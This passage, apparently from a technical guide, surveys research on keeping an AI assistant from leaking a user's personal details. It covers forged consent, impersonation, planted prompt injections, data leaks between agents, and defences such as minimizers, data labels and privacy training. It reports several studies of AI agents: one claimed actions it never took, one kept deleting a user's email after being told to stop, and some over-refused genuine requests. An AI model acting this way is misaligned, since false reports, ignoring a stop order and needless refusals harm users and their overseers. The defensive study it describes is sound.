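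A counterparty can also state a guess and wait for a reaction. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated conversations between a customer-support agent and a user with 24 personal attributes. When the support agent had memory of earlier sessions, it repeated or presupposed personal details, and the user confirmed them or didn't correct them. The record then revealed more of the user's attributes than it did without memory, and the gap widened from session to session.

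Nobody in that simulation was trying to collect details, but an impersonator could exploit the same habit. Maria's assistant should neither confirm nor correct a statement about her unless the errand depends on it. If it confirms a guess, it should add that to its running record of disclosures, because the counterparty can now be sure of the fact.

### Forged consent

Impersonators can practice on a copy of the model behind an assistant, changing their approach until something works. Zhang and Yang (2025) automated this process in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*. Each scenario had three agents: one whom the private information was about, one that held the information, and one that tried to get it by email or another messaging app. All three ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

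A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the transcripts and rewrote the attacker's instructions. It ran 30 searches in parallel and shared the best discoveries among them. It then rewrote the defender's instructions to stop the new attack, and the cycle repeated. The researchers scored each round by leak velocity, which is 100% if the defender reveals everything in its first action, lower if the information leaks later, and zero if nothing leaks. They ran the search on five scenarios chosen because little leaked at first, then adapted the results to 100 others.

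| Attacker's approach | Defender's instructions | Leak velocity, 5 scenarios | Leak velocity, 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks directly | Protect privacy | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| Claims consent and urgency | Protect privacy | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| Claims consent and urgency | Require the person's own confirmation | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Sends the confirmation itself, posing as that person | Require the person's own confirmation | 42.2% | 17.6% |
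| Sends the confirmation itself, posing as that person | Verify the sender's identity at every step | 7.1% | 2.9% |

The fourth row is the most useful to someone building an agent. The rule requiring confirmation was sensible, but the defender accepted a confirmation sent from the attacker's own account. Zhang and Yang think this trick would never fool a person. The attack's score in the 100 scenarios rose from 17.6% to 32.4% with more guidance on adapting it, and identity checks cut the score to 4.9%.

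The final defense was a long written procedure, and not every model could follow it. Zhang and Yang tested it in the five scenarios with other models as the defender. It reduced GPT-4.1's leak velocity from 6.8% to zero, but reduced that of the weaker GPT-4.1 nano only from 17.1% to 16.1%. The researchers also tried the impersonation attack on GPT-5.1, which was working in a browser with a live Outlook account, and it succeeded in three of five attempts. Five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the weakness also exists outside simulated email.

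### A missing field on a form

A website can collect personal details without lying, just by asking for something the agent doesn't have. Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GapLeak* with a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. The user gave the agent a summary with everything the form required except one item, which the agent could find in private records the user hadn't offered, such as the order history in a logged-in account. The website also had optional fields, with text suggesting that extra information would be useful. It contained no hidden text.

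The agents often searched the private records and typed other details they found there into optional fields, which a person might have left blank. Across three systems for operating a browser, running models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the average disclosure was about 37%. This figure combines two scores from completed errands: how much of the user's off-limits information the agent submitted, taking sensitivity into account, and how many details it submitted about other people, such as travel companions. It is therefore not the share of errands that leaked information.

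Supplying the missing item usually helped. When Claude Haiku 4.5 handled the product return, its score for the user's own details fell from 58.1% to zero once it had the item. But in travel booking, several models followed the website's suggestions more readily and filled in more optional fields when they already had every required fact. In the job application, three of the six models invented an email address on every attempt instead of looking for the real one. This disclosed nothing, but the application failed.

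Telling the agents which records and fields were off limits raised the share of errands they completed without a leak from 10% to 23%. But they also left many more errands unfinished, and completed only about 30% overall, including those with leaks.

Maria's approval of the finished form would come too late, as Cheong and colleagues point out. By then the agent has already opened the private records, and she sees a form that looks complete. A filter on outgoing data can remove details before submission, but it doesn't stop the search either. The agent should stop when it reaches the missing field and ask Maria for that one item, or leave the field blank if the form allows it.

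Some pages and messages also contain instructions written for the agent, a technique called prompt injection. When the con artist in the study by He and colleagues added such instructions in the Chinese tasks, the success rate of attacks on GPT-6 rose from 16.9% to 42.5%. The rate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the instructions revealed the attacker. Builders therefore need to test resistance to persuasion and to planted instructions separately.

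### When another agent asks

Models may reveal information more readily when they are told the recipient is software. In *The Interlocutor Effect*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) gave four now-old models confidential records, a policy on sharing them and up to 222 requests for the data. They varied the reply format and one sentence that described the recipient as either a person using a secure portal or an automated agent, and collected 3,464 responses in total.

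When answering in plain text, the models leaked protected data in 83.3% of replies to people and 94.8% of replies to agents. When they had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, the rates were nearly equal, at 82.6% and 83.1%.

The rates are high because the requests were designed to extract data. In a test without such pressure, the models leaked in 12% of replies. It's also unclear whether the word "agent" caused the difference. In a follow-up, GPT-4o leaked an average of 4.2 fields to an ordinary person, 4.8 to a human software engineer and 5.0 to an agent. The last two figures were too close to tell apart, so any technical-sounding recipient may have a similar effect. Llama 3.3 had the largest difference in the main test but showed no significant effect in a controlled follow-up.

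A builder can apply the same disclosure list to a counterparty and its software. For example, an agent working for a bicycle seller should get exactly the information the seller would get, and someone who claims to be an automated system should get no additional information for that reason.

The other agent may also pass on what it learns. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) simulated teams of cooperating agents in 485 scenarios. Even without an attack, routine coordination exposed protected information to unauthorized agents in up to 52.2% of cases in some team arrangements. This never happened in teams of two, because there was no third agent to receive the information. Maria's assistant can't see how many agents work behind the one it is talking to.

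### The seller's questions

Wanting the best price gives a seller an honest reason to be curious. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 open-weight models bargain for a simulated user in 1,435 scenarios, including refunds, deposits and private sales. The user had some private facts and a limit, the worst terms they would accept. The counterparty followed a fixed script, which let Liu calculate what a disclosure cost.

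Depending on the model, agents revealed the user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. When the counterparty probed for the limit or used a pretext to ask for a private fact, they disclosed the information 2% to 56% of the time. They followed an instruction planted in the counterparty's message 5% to 57% of the time.

Planted instructions added 16 percentage points to the share of negotiations in which a model breached its duties, and pretexts added four. False deadlines and false claims of authority had no measurable effect, but the claims of authority were about price, such as an invented legal cap on a refund. We can infer little from them about someone who claims a right to see Maria's records, and Zhang and Yang's results suggest that a false claim of consent can work very well.

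Suppose Maria would pay up to $80 for the bicycle and the seller would accept $60. Liu measures surplus, the share of that $20 range that the agent wins for its user. A careful rule-based agent achieved an average surplus of 0.70, equivalent to buying the bicycle for $66. When Liu added one sentence revealing the user's limit, the agent's surplus fell to zero, equivalent to paying $80. For two language models, the same sentence reduced surplus by about 0.3, or $6, in negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without it. The scripted counterparty always exploited the revealed limit, and real sellers may do so less aggressively.

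A seller may learn a buyer's price limit without asking. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, studied how sellers can infer it from the size and timing of successive offers. Randomizing the offers in 3,000 simulated negotiations made these inferences 43% to 50% less accurate, while the success rate stayed above 90%.

Knowing the most Maria will pay helps the seller charge her more, but it doesn't help him impersonate her. Her reasons for that limit might help him do so, so the assistant should bargain with numbers alone. If the seller asks why she can't pay more, the assistant can repeat the offer.

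### A procedure for the assistant

When a counterparty asks for a detail that the disclosure list doesn't already allow, or when the assistant can't be sure who is asking, it can take these steps:

1. Ask what the detail is for.
2. Check the asker through a phone number or address that the assistant found independently.
3. Accept consent only from Maria, in the app where she gives the assistant its errands.
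4. Hand identity-check questions to Maria, unless the assistant placed the call to a trusted number and the other party already has the answer on file.
5. Stop if the counterparty asks again for something the assistant has twice refused, and tell Maria.

When someone asks for a user's personal details, it helps for the assistant to ask why they need them, because an honest answer often shows that something less revealing would do. The answer doesn't prove that the asker is honest, since anyone can prepare a reason in advance. If the reason is unrelated to the assistant's task, the assistant can refuse without deciding whether the asker is dishonest.

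The second step is already complete if the assistant called the dentist on the number in Maria's records. If someone calls her and claims to be from the practice, the assistant should hang up and dial that number, not one from the caller or the suspicious message. The bicycle seller probably has no number that the assistant could find independently, so he can't pass this check and gets only what the list allows a stranger.

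A builder should treat a check as done only if the call log shows it. He et al. found 195 instances in which Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to have done something, such as calling the police, without using the tool needed to do it. Even a real check can wrongly pass an impersonator if an accomplice answers, so the agent still shouldn't share details that the errand doesn't require.

The third step rules out any consent that arrives through the counterparty, including an email that seems to come from Maria. This will sometimes be a nuisance, because the assistant will have to ask Maria even when she really has told the receptionist that it could discuss her medication. But answering takes only a tap in the app, which is worth it to block the trick that worked in Zhang and Yang's simulation.

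When the assistant passes an identity-check question to Maria, it should tell her who is asking, which errand the question is for, and whether it could verify who they are. Without these details, she can't judge the request any better than the assistant could.

The limit of two refusals is arbitrary, and a receptionist may repeat a question only because the line is bad. But a long conversation gives an impersonator more chances to get personal details. The con artist in He et al. changed its approach after a refusal, for example from urgency to an emotional appeal. The number of refusals should carry over to the next conversation with the same counterparty. Otherwise, an impersonator could reset it by hanging up and calling again.

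An assistant can also be too cautious. When He and colleagues gave the models genuine requests from real contacts, GPT-5.4 refused 45% of them. Adding a safety prompt cut the success rate of Chinese-language attacks on it from 18.1% to 0.6%, but raised its refusals of genuine requests to 55%. Most of the other models were not cautious enough. They fulfilled more than 86% of the genuine requests, but checked before fulfilling them in fewer than 28% of cases.

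### Why most alarms are false

A builder may want to add a detector that checks each question for signs of reconnaissance and alerts the user if it finds any. If malicious questions are rare, most of its alerts will be false alarms, even if the detector is good.

Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 requests for personal details, and 10 are malicious. The detector catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It catches nine of the 10, but it also flags about 49 of the 990 honest requests, for a total of about 58 alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is

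$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.90 \times 10}{0.90 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 990} = \frac{9}{58.5} \approx 15\%$$

Catching all 10 malicious requests would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%, so a builder should usually work on false alarms first. The share also depends on who is asking. If 100 of the 1,000 requests were malicious, as might happen on a marketplace full of strangers, the original detector would be right in two alarms out of three. The detector is therefore more useful on messages from strangers than on calls to the dentist.

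Published accuracy figures don't show that the problem is solved. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. But even if all 381 had been genuine, a detector that wrongly flags 0.8% of genuine messages would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. At that rate, it would flag about eight of the 990 honest requests. Questions put to an agent in the middle of an errand may also be harder to classify than phishing emails.

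If Maria's assistant receives ten such requests a day, she gets 58 alarms in 100 days, 49 of them false. She may well start approving requests without reading them, including the nine that were flagged correctly. None of these experiments measured how soon that happens, so a builder has to test the alarms on users to find out.

The assistant can interrupt Maria less often by handling some alarms itself. It can refuse to give a detail in the "never" class without disturbing her. If it could give the detail, it can first call back on a number it found independently. Suppose these steps settle four out of five false alarms but none of the real ones. Maria then gets about 19 interruptions instead of 58, and nearly half concern a malicious request. She can review less urgent alarms in a daily summary, but not one raised while a receptionist is waiting on the line.

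The detector also misses one malicious request in ten, so the assistant should never share something just because the detector didn't flag the request.

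## Enforcing limits outside the model

Maria can tell her assistant never to give out her date of birth, and its builder can add rules about who may have it, but while the model has the date, whether it obeys depends on how it interprets each conversation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. If ordinary software keeps the date out of the model's input, the model can't reveal it, whatever a counterparty writes.

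The written procedure from Zhang and Yang's search told the agent to verify identities and wait for consent. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) retested it in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. An agent following the procedure leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items under attacks from that search, but 43.8% to 75.6% under three new kinds of attack. These made disclosure look like ordinary shared work, drew information from what the agent left unchanged, or split the request and the answer between two channels. The procedure started only when a request for information arrived, so the model never ran the checks if it didn't recognize the request.

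An earlier, simpler version of the procedure leaked less than the more elaborate one under all three new attacks (13.3% to 54.7%). It also completed 75.9% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% for the elaborate version.

### The landlord's email in five steps

A protected system divides the work on Maria's email about the boiler among several components:

1. A minimizer reads the errand and Maria's full profile, and passes on only her name, her address, the fault and the days she is home.
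2. A writing model drafts the email from those details.
3. A checker inspects the draft and the command that will send it, then removes or blocks anything the landlord shouldn't get.
4. Maria approves a preview.
5. The system adds an entry to the running record and deletes its working notes.

Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that tests an agent across all its data sources under one privacy policy.

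### Keeping the profile from the writing model

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, introduced the split between the first two steps. Their minimizer is a language model that sees the user's task and profile but nothing from the counterparty. A second model talks to the counterparty but sees only the details the minimizer selected. If $t$ is the task, $U$ the profile and $q$ the counterparty's question, the agent's answer is

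$$A\big(q,\ t,\ M(t, U)\big)$$

where $M$ is the minimizer and $A$ the second model. The question $q$ never reaches $M$, so the counterparty can't influence the selection. It may still trick the second model, but it can get only what the minimizer passed on. If an honest counterparty needs something more, the system asks the user.

The test used 20 invented profiles of 26 details each and eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant table. The counterparty asked for one detail at a time, either plainly or with an invented reason to ignore the usual norms. In the main comparison, which left out the hardest details and tasks, an unprotected Gemini Ultra agent withheld 94.4% of what it should have when asked plainly, but only 45.2% when manipulated. With the split, it withheld 96.7% under manipulation. The split also reduced the share of legitimate questions it answered correctly from 98.2% to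 87.3%.

Those are favorable conditions. When the agent had to answer in its own words on the full set of tasks, the split version withheld 84.2% under manipulation and answered 80.4% of legitimate questions. Gemini Ultra had also labeled what was appropriate to share, which probably helped its score. GPT-4 with the same split withheld 86.8% in the main comparison.

The minimizer also makes mistakes. It passed on the user's name in 37% of the cases where it should have withheld it, and the user's age in half. It works less well when the task is described vaguely. When the researchers gave only the general area, such as health care, the share withheld in response to plain questions fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. Maria's system should therefore give the minimizer "report the broken boiler and offer days for a repair" rather than "deal with the landlord". For common errands, a builder can replace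 the minimizer's judgment with a fixed disclosure list. Bagdasarian and colleagues object that fixed lists can't keep up with new tasks and unstructured data such as emails, so a model may still have to handle unusual errands.

Later research systems, including CaMeL and FIDES, combined a similar split with labels on the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces their version of the split to a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions. CaMeL and FIDES use it mainly to stop planted instructions, whereas AirGapAgent keeps private data away from the model that reads the untrusted text.

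### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label along as the agent uses the data, and checks it before anything leaves. One kind of label lists who may read the item. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the method to an agent's command line, states the rule for such labels: data may leave only if every recipient may read it. If $R_i$ is the set of permitted readers of item $i$, and $D$ is the set of recipients, the software sends a draft only when

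$$D \subseteq \bigcap_i R_i$$

so each recipient must be a permitted reader of every item that went into the draft.

Suppose only Maria and her landlord may see which days she is home, and only Maria and her dentist may see a letter from the dentist. If the writing model reads both while drafting an email to the landlord, only Maria may see the draft, so the software blocks the email. It also blocks a reply that copies in a plumber until Maria adds him as a reader.

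This rule would also have helped the bicycle seller. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) cites a news report that Meta's Muse gave out a user's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house. A label that excluded buyers would have blocked that message even if the model had classified it as helpful.

Labels block too much. The email to the landlord may contain nothing from the dentist's letter, but the software can't see which inputs shaped the model's words. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that, for now, a system has to assume the output carries the labels of every input. *Sightline* (2026) calls these excess labels "label creep" and reduces them by estimating which inputs influenced each action. In a test with planted instructions, it let through none of 34 attack calls.

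A simpler remedy is to give the model less to read. A writing model that never opens the dentist's letter doesn't pick up the letter's label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise recommends adding labels on top of least-privilege access, which lets an agent open only what its task requires. Cheong and colleagues' agents searched private records for one missing item, which shows why checking only what an agent sends out isn't enough.

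Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal, which relaxes the blocking rule. It labels records by their source, such as an email's sender, and ordinary code intercepts every command that writes or shares something. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate language model compares the outgoing text with the protected records the agent has read. That model never receives the conversation, and it outputs only "safe" or "blocked".

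The researchers ran 105 attack scenarios and 105 harmless tasks three times each. FlowSeal leaked 0.5% to 2.3% of the sensitive items under the three new attacks and completed 72.4% of the harmless tasks. The researchers also tested FlowSeal with parts removed against the attack disguised as shared work, to see what each part contributed.

| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
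| Written instructions only | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No guidance for the agent on using the system | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interception of outgoing commands | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Blocks all messages to unknown recipients | 1.3% | 0% |
| Allows all messages to unknown recipients | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Interception and the content check both matter. Without the check, the system either leaks a quarter of the items or does no useful work for anyone it doesn't already recognize.

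FlowSeal's largest drawback was that it often failed to share records when sharing was appropriate. When the person was willing to consent, it delivered only 32.7% of the records, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for the other defenses, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often. Maria's landlord, for example, might wait for details she would gladly have sent. FlowSeal also increased running time by 37%.

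In a small trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one of the attacks obtained 34.7% of the sensitive items from an agent with a purely advisory privacy check, and none from an agent with FlowSeal. The trial counted only facts copied word for word, and FlowSeal most often misses paraphrases, so its true leak rate is probably above zero.

### Rewriting what goes out

It's better to remove the stray sentence from the boiler email than to block the email and leave Maria without heating. ToolMinimize, Li and Xu's software for scoring and trimming personal details, does this after the model has filled in a command and before the command runs. The basic version uses fixed rules and typically takes under two milliseconds.

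The basic version doesn't filter the body of an email, which is where Maria needs it to. An email must have a body, so this version treats everything in the body as necessary. Li and Xu added an optional check in which a language model judges each detail it finds against the user's task. In 90 test scenarios, the check raised the average reduction in their privacy score from 71.1% to 90.9%, and it removed every detected detail that didn't belong in the 21 emails and messages. It also added about 0.8 seconds per command, which is fine for an email but awkward on a phone call.

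The earlier finding that every rewritten command remained usable meant that each was still validly formatted, with its required fields filled in. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks from start to finish, 16 worked as before. The other four were map searches that had lost the address they were meant to find.

The reductions also count only details that the software detected, and any it missed were sent unchanged. Its basic rules found 43.5% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding a tool that recognizes names raised this to 73.9%.

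### What the final check misses

Preparing one email creates several other copies of Maria's details. The minimizer sends a message to the writing model, the assistant may search her calendar, the system may save notes for next time, and a log may record all of it. A checker that reads only the finished email misses these copies.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured such leaks in 1,000 invented scenarios from health care, finance, law and business. The median scenario contained 29 sensitive details, and the task needed three of them. Five models, all now old, ran each scenario both as a single agent and as a pair in which one agent delegated to the other.

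| Where the researchers looked | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Commands sent to outside tools (smaller sample) | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |

Logs leaked more often than commands to tools, because models wrote down details in their reasoning that they then decided not to send.

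In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the messages or memory contained a leak but the final output did not. The paper describes this as the share of violations that an output check misses, but it is a share of all runs. Among runs with a leak in the output, messages or memory, the check would have missed about 60%.

In these figures, a detail counts as leaked if one agent gives it to another that doesn't need it, even inside the same system. Maria's landlord learns nothing from such a leak, but each extra copy is something a thief could find, and commands to outside tools do reach other companies.

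Filters can also work on internal messages. In 120 scenarios, El Yagoubi and colleagues masked unneeded details in messages between agents and in memory. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where the agents had a legitimate need to share. A filter on the final output alone, tested separately, left internal leaks unchanged.

Stored memory needs its own protection because later conversations can retrieve it. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested two agents that looked up similar past requests to help with new ones. Thirty prompts sent with only ordinary access extracted 50 of 200 stored requests from a medical records agent and 26 of 200 from a shopping agent. The number extracted from the medical agent rose from 31 when it stored 50 requests to 59 when it stored 500. Deleting old entries therefore reduces what an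 attacker can get.

Maria's assistant should keep a separate memory for each counterparty, so that a conversation with the seller can't retrieve notes about the landlord. Separate memories won't stop a malicious tool she has connected herself. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), such a tool extracted up to 80.0% of stored records despite barriers between users, and 47.0% when users had triggered it only 20 times.

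Once the landlord has confirmed a repair date, the system can delete the draft, the minimizer's selection and the detailed log, and keep only the entry in the running record. Deletion is hard to enforce because a fact may survive in a summary or a backup. Lahjouji and Colaco found no control that yet meets the duty to delete what an agent has stored in memory.

### Approval by the user

A preview is the last chance to stop the email, and it works only if Maria reads it. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user requested. One group approved or denied every action. A second decided only on actions that a model referred to them, and a third began by setting standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never".

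| Actions beyond the task | Decided every action | Model referred some | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Reading private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Reading bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |

The rules decided little in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the resulting requests. The comparison with the third group is rough, since its members saw only the actions their own rules referred to them. The data was also invented, so approving access to someone's messages had no real consequences.

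Yan's results don't show that people make worse approval decisions as they answer more prompts. The group that answered the most prompts approved the smallest share of unwanted actions, but 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

Reports from people who use agents on their own files provide better evidence of fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, accepting the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. Incident reports can't show how often approval prevents harm, because they cover only accidents that happened.

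*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. An assistant shouldn't conclude from a user's last ten approvals that they are happy to share more.

Maria's preview should show the final text, after any rewriting, and name the recipient. It should also point out any details that are new to that recipient, since the people in Zhang, Guo and Li's study could judge a sensitive detail once someone had listed it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links a request to earlier actions and shows their combined consequence. Maria's preview could use the running record to warn her that the department store already holds two of her addresses. If an email contains only details she has already approved for the landlord, the system might send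 it without asking, so that she only has to review exceptions.

### Reworded facts, style and voice

Filters that look for names, numbers and known formats miss most leaks. El Yagoubi and colleagues found that 82% of the leaks they classified were reworded, for example "being treated for diabetes" in place of a diagnostic code. A language model can catch many of these, but FlowSeal's results show that it misses some and also blocks harmless messages.

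None of these filters checks writing style, so the system still has to withhold Maria's writing samples and compare each draft with her old messages.

Voice needs a separate control because a transcript doesn't show whose voice was used. The calling software, not the language model, should choose the voice based on the number dialed, so that the other party can't persuade the model to switch voices.

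The protective components are also attractive targets. The minimizer can read the whole profile, and FlowSeal's checker receives the full text of the protected records, so an attacker who broke into either would get far more than any one email contains. Li and Xu's optional check used GPT-4o, so the safeguard sent personal details to another company. A builder can run these components on the user's device where possible, and give them no memory and no way to send messages.

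Checkers can also be fooled or make mistakes. A draft may quote the landlord's words, which could include instructions aimed at the checker. Limiting the checker to a one-word answer keeps it from reciting records, but it can still wrongly answer "safe". Shim and colleagues didn't test planted instructions. In a separate test, Yan used a model to sort tools by what they do, such as sending or deleting, so that a user's rules could apply to them. Simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

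A builder therefore needs several controls, chosen according to the material each one can protect.

| Control | Personal facts | Writing style | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizer or fixed disclosure list | Yes, for details it withholds | Only if it also withholds writing samples | No |
| Labels and recipient check | Yes, if the labels are right | Stored samples only | Stored recordings only |
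| Filter for names and numbers | Partly; misses rewording | No | No |
| Rewriting of outgoing commands | Partly; misses undetected details | No | No |
| Language model that checks content | Mostly; misses some paraphrases | No | No |
| Comparison with old messages | Only facts in copied sentences | Partly; catches copied phrases | No |
| Preview for the user | Partly; depends on attention | Partly, if the user notices | No, if it shows only text |
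| Voice chosen by the calling software | No | No | Yes, until the user takes over |
| Separate memories and prompt deletion | Limits later theft | Limits theft of samples | Limits theft of the user's own recordings |

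## Training agents to disclose less

Controls outside the model have less to catch if the model rarely overshares. A builder can try to reduce oversharing by writing better instructions or by training the model. Instructions are much cheaper, so it makes sense to try them first.

### Written guidance

Guidance usually goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. In the 2025 talk *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents*, Chaudhuri described trying such guidance on web agents that had leaked irrelevant personal details, but it "did not help very much".

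Later results are more mixed. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 200 invented tasks, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that stressed privacy. The privacy prompt reduced leaks from all six. GPT-5.5 leaked something in 14.5% of its replies, down from 23.3%. But the prompt had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that leaked in 63% of replies with either prompt. The privacy prompt also made some models more likely to leave out information the task needed. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 16.5% of its replies, up from 10.8%.

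The effect of guidance on where agents look for information also varies by model. In the tests by Biéchy and colleagues, a general privacy instruction lowered Mistral Small 3.2's use of confidential sources by six percentage points, made no real difference to Gemma 4's, and raised Qwen3.6's from 36.5% to 39.2%. Intrusiveness labels on the sources lowered the rate for all five models, but by only 3.6 points for Gemma. With both the instruction and the labels, Gemma's rate fell by 17 points. The instruction may have given the model a reason to use the labels, but the experiment can't confirm that.

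Builders should also test guidance when the agent can't ask the user. Without any guidance, the most cautious model, gpt-oss-120b, opened confidential sources in 10% of runs when it could ask the user and in 42% when it couldn't.

Failed lookups cause a similar problem. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models choose between narrow and more powerful tools when either could do the job. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five of 544 scenarios, but in another 48 it switched to a powerful tool after temporary errors from one or two narrow ones. Maria's assistant might open her whole mailbox if a calendar search times out. Instructions were of limited help after such failures. Showing agents how much power each tool has seems more useful. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), this cut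 unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format didn't help.

A detailed checklist can reduce leaks more than general advice. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a prompt that makes the model list each flow of information using the five parameters of contextual integrity, then decide whether to allow it. In live tests with OpenAI's o3, replacing a general privacy prompt with PrivacyChecker cut the leak rate from 24.3% to 6.7% on tasks with two tools, and from 28.6% to 16.7% on tasks with three.

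Even a good prompt can give different results from one run to the next. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a study in which GPT-5's privacy violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from one to 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. Prompts that stressed privacy made models share either everything or nothing.

### Examples and pairs of replies

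Training changes the model itself, so its behavior depends less on the prompt. The simplest method is to train the model to imitate examples of good replies. In a good example for Maria's check-up, the agent gives her name and appointment time, and gives her date of birth only when the receptionist asks for it.

*It Takes Two* (2026) tested a version of this method in which Qwen3-4B copied replies from a larger model that had received explanations of what to share. The share of test replies free of restricted details rose from 33% to 71%. But the share that contained everything the task needed fell from 75% to 59%, and leaks on PrivacyLens, a separate test involving tools, barely changed. One likely reason is that the model was trained to continue another model's sentences rather than its own.

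Preference training lets a model learn from bad replies, which are no use as examples to copy. The model receives two replies to the same request and learns to make the better one more likely. In an email to Maria's landlord, the better reply might say that the boiler is broken and Maria is home on Tuesday, and the worse one might add that she is recovering from an operation.

In *PrivAct*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models this way to check and revise drafts. Their scoring gave credit for helpfulness only if a reply leaked nothing, so being helpful couldn't make up for even a small leak. With Mistral-7B, the trained system leaked in 11.4% of replies, compared with 23.7% for an untrained system that used separate models to spot and judge private details. The two systems were about equally helpful.

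The improvement didn't carry over reliably to a second benchmark, ConfAIde. Cheng and colleagues report gains for every model, but their figures are mixed. When models had to keep a secret in a free-form answer, Mistral-7B's failure rate fell from 95% to between 80% and 84%, while the rates for Llama-8B and Qwen-4B hardly changed or rose slightly.

### A reward for finishing with less

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, software scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. The score, or reward, can add points for finishing the task and subtract points for each needless disclosure. For example, an attempt might earn 1 point for finishing the task and lose 0.6 for giving a birth date that nobody needed.

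The assistant tries three times to move Maria's check-up at a practice that can find her by name. In the first attempt, it gives her date of birth without being asked, moves the appointment and scores 0.4. In the second, it refuses the task and scores 0. In the third, it moves the appointment using only her name and the old time, and scores 1.

Many training methods compare each attempt's score with the group's average, which is 0.47 here. The minimal attempt scores 0.53 above average, so training strongly reinforces that behavior. The oversharing attempt is slightly below average and the refusal far below. But if the group had included no minimal attempt, oversharing would have scored higher than refusal, and training would have reinforced it. A builder can reduce that risk by sampling more attempts or starting with a few good examples.

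The penalty must apply only to needless disclosures. Suppose a different clinic can't open a patient's file without a date of birth, and half of calls still fail because no appointment is free. A penalty that ignored need would deduct 0.6 every time the assistant gave the date.

| What the assistant does at this clinic | Reward if only needless disclosure costs 0.6 | Reward if every disclosure costs 0.6 |
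|---|---|---|
| Gives the date and moves the appointment | 1 | 0.4 |
| Gives the date, but no appointment is free | 0 | −0.6 |
| Average when half the calls succeed | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Refuses to give the date | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty applies even to details the errand requires, refusing is the better policy, so the model would learn to abandon an errand it could often have finished. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* when they rewarded a model that advises an agent only for protecting private details. On new scenarios, the agent withheld 97.4% of what it should have, but shared only 48.0% of what the other person was entitled to know.

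The disclosure list can specify when a detail is needed. A detail marked "give if asked" would carry a penalty of 0.6 if the assistant volunteered it and no penalty if the receptionist asked for it. The training calls need to include some receptionists who ask and some who don't, or the model may learn to give the detail always or never.

### Results from training with rewards

Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on a reward of this kind. GPT-4 wrote about 700 invented tasks, each with some details that the answer required and others that it had to leave out. The reward was

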